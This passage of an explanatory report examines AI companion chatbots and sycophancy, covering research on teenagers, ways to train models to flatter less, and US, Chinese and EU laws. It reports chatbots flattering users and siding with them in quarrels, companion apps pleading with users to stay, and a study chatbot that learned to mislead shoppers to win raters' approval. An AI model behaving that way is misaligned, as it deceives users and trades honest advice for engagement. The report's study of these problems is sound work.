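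In the posts, users described companions as a comfort, a way to explore their identity, and a place to rehearse relationships. They also described companions replacing people and disrupting schoolwork and friendships. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. Reminding teenagers that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little for those already attached, much as warning labels did little to weaken flattery in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

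These posts can't show how common such problems are, because the researchers searched for signs of overreliance and told the language model to look for quotations about dependence, distress and the replacement of human support. A teenager who used a companion for a month and got bored would probably never have posted. The ages are also guesses, based on clues such as mentions of teachers and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's "teenager" labels were correct, but nobody verified the writers' real ages.

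In 2024 the psychologist Shunsen Huang and colleagues reported on more than 3,800 Chinese adolescents whom they had questioned twice, and the results give some support to the sceptics. The share classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents with more mental health problems were more likely to become dependent later, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This fits the idea that troubled teenagers turn to AI better than it fits the idea that AI makes them troubled. However, the study measured anxiety and depression, and a teenager can become worse at handling quarrels without becoming anxious or depressed.

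Little of the research on children and AI has looked at relationships. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a review of documents on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, in which only 5.26% of the research dealt with forming relationships and attachment. Yet in preliminary findings from a workshop at the University of Oulu in Finland, many children described AI as a friend and said they felt attached to it, while parents and teachers were surprised that children were actively chatting with AI.

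### From adult trials to minors

The main experiments on conflict, dependence and satisfaction with friends all recruited adults. Some of their findings probably apply to minors, at least in direction. Cheng's participants felt more in the right after a chatbot took their side, and there is little reason to think teenagers would be immune. The effect could be larger in teenagers because they have less experience to weigh against the chatbot's judgement, or smaller because they may soon hear their friends' opinions of the quarrel at school.

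Findings of no harm in adults are harder to apply to children. Kirk and colleagues found almost no difference in emotional and social health between adults who used a warm chatbot for a month and those who used a cold one. But a child could use a chatbot for years. An adult's friendships may also survive a month of neglect better than those of a child who has just changed schools. And if adults who set their own limits still use social media more than they want to, children may find it harder to limit their chatbot use because their self-control is still developing.

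Researchers can't simply repeat the adult trials with children. Few ethics committees would let them assign 13-year-olds to a chatbot expected to create dependence, or to one that told every child they were in the wrong. Parents normally have to consent too, so a trial would probably miss children who have told only a chatbot about trouble at home.

It is easier to justify taking a product away or improving it. Meng and colleagues took one away by having parents of autistic children put a talking robot in the cupboard. A school that already uses an assistant could give some classes a version that encourages pupils to talk to friends they have quarrelled with, and leave the other classes with the usual version. Psychologists often ask every child in a class to name their friends, then check whether those friends name them back. Researchers could compare these lists at the end of the year instead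 of relying on pupils' opinions of their own social skills.

### Restriction and the isolated teenager

Those who favour restriction mostly argue that companies should bear the burden of proof. The American Institute for Boys and Men wants society to treat AI companions as "developmental technology", whose makers must "prove then scale" instead of releasing products and watching what happens. This argument doesn't need proof of harm, which is a strength while the evidence is so thin. But it is unclear what would count as proof of safety. If the worry is about growing up with a companion for ten years, a three-month trial can't settle it, and requiring ten-year results before release would amount to a ban.

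Others object to particular products or patterns of use. The study covered by Electronic Specifier warns of relationship "deskilling" and calls for a ban on sexualised companions for minors. The case for that ban doesn't depend on deskilling, which nobody has measured directly in teenagers who use these apps. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers harm that may build up over a whole relationship even if no single message is harmful. The website's example is a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle arguments with friends instead of talking to them.

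In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) thinks the British government has misjudged the problem by planning to keep under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. Teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT, McStay writes, and treat it as a confidant, not a romantic partner. The Australian finding that children drift from homework to personal matters supports this. However, children at the Oulu workshop did talk about AI girlfriends and boyfriends, and a product that few children use can still seriously harm those who do.

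Defenders of companion chatbots point to teenagers who have few people to confide in. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a British report that also warns of dependence, says early research suggests companions can offer cheap, accessible support and may relieve loneliness. For example, a gay 15-year-old whose family is hostile may be unable to ask anyone he knows for advice without revealing more than is safe. He wouldn't have talked to his father about it anyway, so the chatbot doesn't replace that conversation. Leaver notes that in eSafety's survey, LGBTQIA+ young people and children with disabilities were more likely than others to use companions. That fits the defenders' account, but it doesn't show that the companions helped.

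People who warn about companion chatbots and people who see benefits in them are often describing the same teenagers. The American Institute for Boys and Men lists isolated, neurodivergent and distressed boys among those most affected, and these boys also have the most to gain from a patient listener. Children and Screens finds in research on autistic children that robots may improve their social interaction but may also reinforce their avoidance of difficult situations. A companion chatbot could give an isolated boy the confidence to join a chess club, or make him content to stay at home. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow isolated teenagers with and without companion chatbots for at least a school year and compare how many friends they made.

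## What design, user choice and law can change

A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose users to one that doesn't. Cheng's participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, and in one of Ibrahim's studies, 54.6% of the people who tried three versions chose the sycophantic one. Suppose 1,000 people regularly ask a chatbot about their quarrels, and its maker replaces it with a more candid version. If 150 of them, probably those who most dislike criticism, move to a more flattering rival, the other 850 get better advice than before and those 150 get worse advice.

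This pressure has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked flattery that was heavier than usual, and people who use a chatbot for work have good reason to want accurate answers. The pressure is probably strongest on companion apps, because people open them to feel better. Companies could still train their models differently, users could choose settings that make a chatbot more candid, and governments could impose the same rules on every company at once, so that none loses users by changing first.

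### Training models to flatter less

Developers have known how to reduce some kinds of sycophancy for years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models would agree with a user about a wrong sum even when they could otherwise identify the error. The researchers then trained the models on examples where the correct answer to a claim didn't depend on the user's stated opinion, and the models became less likely to follow the user's opinion. The method worked best when the researchers first removed claims that the model couldn't classify correctly on its own. Because it relies on claims with known answers, the method is hard to apply to family quarrels, which have no agreed set of correct answers.

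OpenAI later trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, by scoring its replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI measured this itself, and GPT-4o was easy to improve on. But Anthropic also halved Claude's sycophancy in conversations about relationships from one version to another in 2026, so companies can apparently make large reductions when they try.

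An easier method is to change the prompt rather than the model. In *Ask don't tell* (2026), Dubois and colleagues found that models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, especially if the users sound certain. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, "I was right to walk out of my sister's dinner" would become "Was I right to walk out of my sister's dinner?" Users can also do this themselves, though they may not think of it when they are angry.

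Developers can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give way may fail to change its mind when it should. If the brother adds that his sister's teasing was about his recent divorce, a good adviser should take his side somewhat more. A test that counted every such change as sycophancy would reward models for ignoring relevant new information.

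Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules against flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. These are good rules, but OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

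After that episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to block releases over personality problems, which addresses the incentive problem most directly because it lets the company reject a version that users like. That promise will be hardest to keep when a competitor is gaining users, and outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept it.

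### Learning from how advice turns out

A company could train its chatbot on users' later reports of how advice turned out, rather than on their first impressions of it. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a version of this with a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers. Training on raters' immediate judgments taught the chatbot to mislead shoppers about what products offered. The chatbot became more truthful and served people better when raters saw a simulation of what happened next before judging the advice.

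A company can't judge a chatbot's advice about quarrels as quickly as a shopper can check whether a television has the feature they wanted. The company would need to know which reply each user received, what the user did, and how the relationship fared some weeks later. It would also have to assign replies at random, since a chatbot that gets more serious quarrels will seem to give worse advice than it does.

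A large company could collect enough data to compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose 60% of users make up with the other person within two weeks of using the current version, and 62% do after using a more candid one. The company would need about 9,300 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one user in twenty answered, it would have to ask about 190,000 people per version. OpenAI, for example, has hundreds of millions of weekly users.

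It is hard to choose which outcomes to use when judging a chatbot's advice about a quarrel. Making up is usually good, but a woman who leaves a violent partner shouldn't count as a failure. A company could ask users a month later whether they still think the advice was fair, but someone who owed an apology and never made it may say yes. The other person's opinion would help, but that person hasn't agreed to take part. A company could reasonably begin with a few outcomes that most people would accept, such as whether the two people have talked since, and use them to compare versions of the chatbot before trying to train on them.

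### Personalities, reminders and warnings

Since late 2025, ChatGPT has let users choose among several personalities, including one called Candid. This accommodates different tastes, but the people who choose Candid probably already take criticism well. Choosing a personality may also change only the chatbot's tone, which made little difference in Cheng's experiments, so a brusque chatbot that still takes the user's side would not help much.

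People sometimes choose to restrain themselves, as most of Allcott's participants did when offered daily limits on social media. A chatbot could similarly let users choose, while calm, to have it always present the other person's side in a quarrel, with a day's delay before they could turn this off. The setting would have to stay in force when they later asked for sympathy. This seems technically possible, since Kirk's steered chatbots resisted similar requests.

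Break reminders are a simpler measure. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT for long sessions in August 2025, and several laws now require them for companion chatbots. A reminder every three hours will miss most users, including many who are becoming dependent. In Fang's trial, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour before work, an hour at lunch and two hours at night might never see one.

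Reminders are also easier to ignore than limits, and they address time spent rather than the chatbot's effect on how people handle conflict. A chatbot can persuade someone in a few minutes that he owes no apology. Warnings about sycophancy address that problem more directly, but they didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence in Ibrahim's experiment. Reminders may still help people who lose track of time, and they cost almost nothing to add.

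### What the laws cover

As of December 2026, the US laws in force on companion chatbots mostly deal with disclosure and suicide. Stronger laws take effect in 2027, but they mainly protect minors. China's rules already restrict products that make adults dependent on them.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Whether it reaches engagement optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | All users, with extra duties for known minors | No |
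| New York's first companion law | In force | All users of companions | No |
| New York's second companion law | Begins January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Partly |
| California's Adam's Law | Most duties begin July 2027 | Minors | Partly |
| China's interim measures | In force | All users, with extra rules for minors | Yes, if the aim is dependence |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | All users | Only if manipulation causes significant harm |

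California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might otherwise be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft also required reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. Legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed.

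New York's first law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), has a similar suicide rule and requires a notice every three hours telling users, including adults, that they aren't talking to a human. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it might not cover ChatGPT, although far more people confide in ChatGPT than in Replika. California defines a companion by what it can do, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect its laws to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

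Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Its text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" toward minors without defining either term. It also prohibits replies that optimise engagement, but only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company with weak guardrails could therefore do a good deal to optimise engagement without breaking that clause.

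The same law bars chatbots from giving minors replies framed as personal opinions. A chatbot that told a 15-year-old "I think you owe her an apology" might break this rule. The rule doesn't prevent candour, since the chatbot could say instead that many people would expect an apology. But a cautious company might have its chatbot avoid judging quarrels at all.

Adam's Law is more specific. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from praising children excessively, discouraging breaks, or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, a child will get at most an hour per session and two hours a day with one company's chatbots, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations. Only parents can change these defaults. The memory rule could reduce flattery as well as attachment, since OpenAI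 has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse.

The law has some gaps. It ends SB 243's break-reminder requirement on 1 January 2027, but the new reminders don't begin until July, so California will apparently require none for six months. A child who reaches the two-hour limit can open another company's app. The risk assessments cover severe psychological harm but not a gradual loss of the ability to apologise or compromise.

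Oregon and Washington also have laws that take effect in January. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that these laws restrict manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as messages in which a chatbot acts as if it has been abandoned. De Freitas found such messages on several companion apps. But none of these American laws directly stops a company from training a chatbot on adults' approval, or from releasing whichever version brings the most adults back.

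China's interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and sustain an emotional relationship. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), companies may not make it a goal of the service to create dependence or replace social contact. They also may not cater to users so much that they induce dependence and damage users' real relationships. Just Security's English account has "or" instead of "and" between these two harms, and proving both would be much harder than proving either.

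The measures also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and they forbid chatbots from prolonging a conversation to stop a user from leaving. This covers the "before you go" lines that kept people longest in De Freitas's experiment. Ordinary fines are at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), but regulators can also suspend a service.

These are the broadest rules on the subject, but it isn't clear how well they work. Just Security notes that the required safety assessments don't score emotional dependence separately. A company could also tune a chatbot for return visits, argue that its goal is usefulness, and still produce some dependence. OpenAI's defence of its return rates shows how easily a company could make that argument.

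Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, or that exploits vulnerabilities such as age to similar effect. These bans might cover a companion chatbot that tricked a lonely pensioner into spending his savings, but they almost certainly don't cover one that makes its users slightly less willing to apologise.

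The United States has no comparable federal law. The House of Representatives passed a child safety package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that it left out the duty of care that senators consider essential. A Senate committee then advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

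### Inquiries and trials

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit the harm to children and make money from engagement. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which doesn't itself lead to penalties. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

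In October 2026 the FTC went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The list doesn't include flattery or return rates, though the marketing documents could show what the companies promised users. Levy reports that eight states also sued OpenAI that month, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

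Social media companies have already lost cases about design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in total. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law.

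In the Los Angeles case, the woman's lawyers blamed the design of the products, such as endless scrolling, rather than other users' posts, for which American law largely shields platforms. Lawyers could make a similar argument about a chatbot that pleads with users to stay. But a verdict about one person's injuries is weak evidence about average users, and courts need an injury they can recognise. Someone who became depressed might have a case, but someone who lost a friend after a year of flattering advice would struggle to prove that the advice was the cause.

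### Objections to regulation

Critics consider many of the new laws paternalistic. Mullin (2026) makes this objection to a federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age checks and blanket bans borrowed from social media don't work, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

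Adam's Law partly addresses this by letting parents change its time limits. That works well for families that discuss such things, but much less well for a gay teenager who can't ask hostile parents for more time with the only adviser he trusts. The case for limiting adults' use is weaker because they can judge their own interests. But the popularity of Allcott's limits shows that many adults want help with self-control, and a rule requiring companies to offer such help would let adults choose whether to use it.

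Rules about what a chatbot may say also raise questions of free expression. A ban on flattery restricts speech that is usually lawful, and American courts haven't settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's replies. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech. China's rules are a stronger reason for concern, because the article that forbids excessive catering to users also forbids content that goes against "core socialist values". A government that can regulate how chatbots respond to users can use the same power to make them agree with the government.

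Legislators can reduce this danger by regulating what companies do rather than which opinions chatbots express in political or personal disputes. They could require companies to give users an easy exit, or to disclose whether they select models by how often users return.

Another objection is that regulation can deprive people of comfort they rely on. When China's measures took effect, the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed the personas that users had built, with about ten days' notice. Just Security describes users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives, although some parents were relieved. Users could still move to smaller apps that kept running.

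But the measures prohibit inducing dependence and don't require companies to remove every adult's persona. The companies apparently chose the simplest way to comply. Regulators could demand longer notice and let companies keep a companion's warmth while removing its pleas for users to stay. Flourish was the only app in De Freitas's audit that never used such pleas, which suggests that a product can offer support without them.

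The objection about measurement is the hardest to answer, because New York doesn't define sycophancy and California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is open to interpretation. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council complained that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools. The final text exempts research tools only if they can't discuss anything else, so it would still cover a homework tutor that could also chat about a pupil's bad day.

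Researchers disagree about measurement too. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticises the lack of human judgement in this research. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) study how a prompt's wording affects the result. Published rates of sycophancy vary widely with the questions asked, so a company could choose a test that makes its chatbot look less sycophantic.

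Regulators could avoid some of these problems by testing for consistency. They could give a chatbot the brother's account of the birthday dinner in one conversation and the sister's in another. If it sided with both, it would be sycophantic no matter who was at fault. Cheng and other researchers used a test of this kind in an earlier study, *ELEPHANT*, and found that models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts.

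Such a test would not settle individual cases, and companies could train their models to pass it. Regulators would need to keep changing the stories and check the results against real conversations. But a rule based on an imperfect measure of sycophancy can still be useful if it catches the chatbots that nearly always take the user's side.
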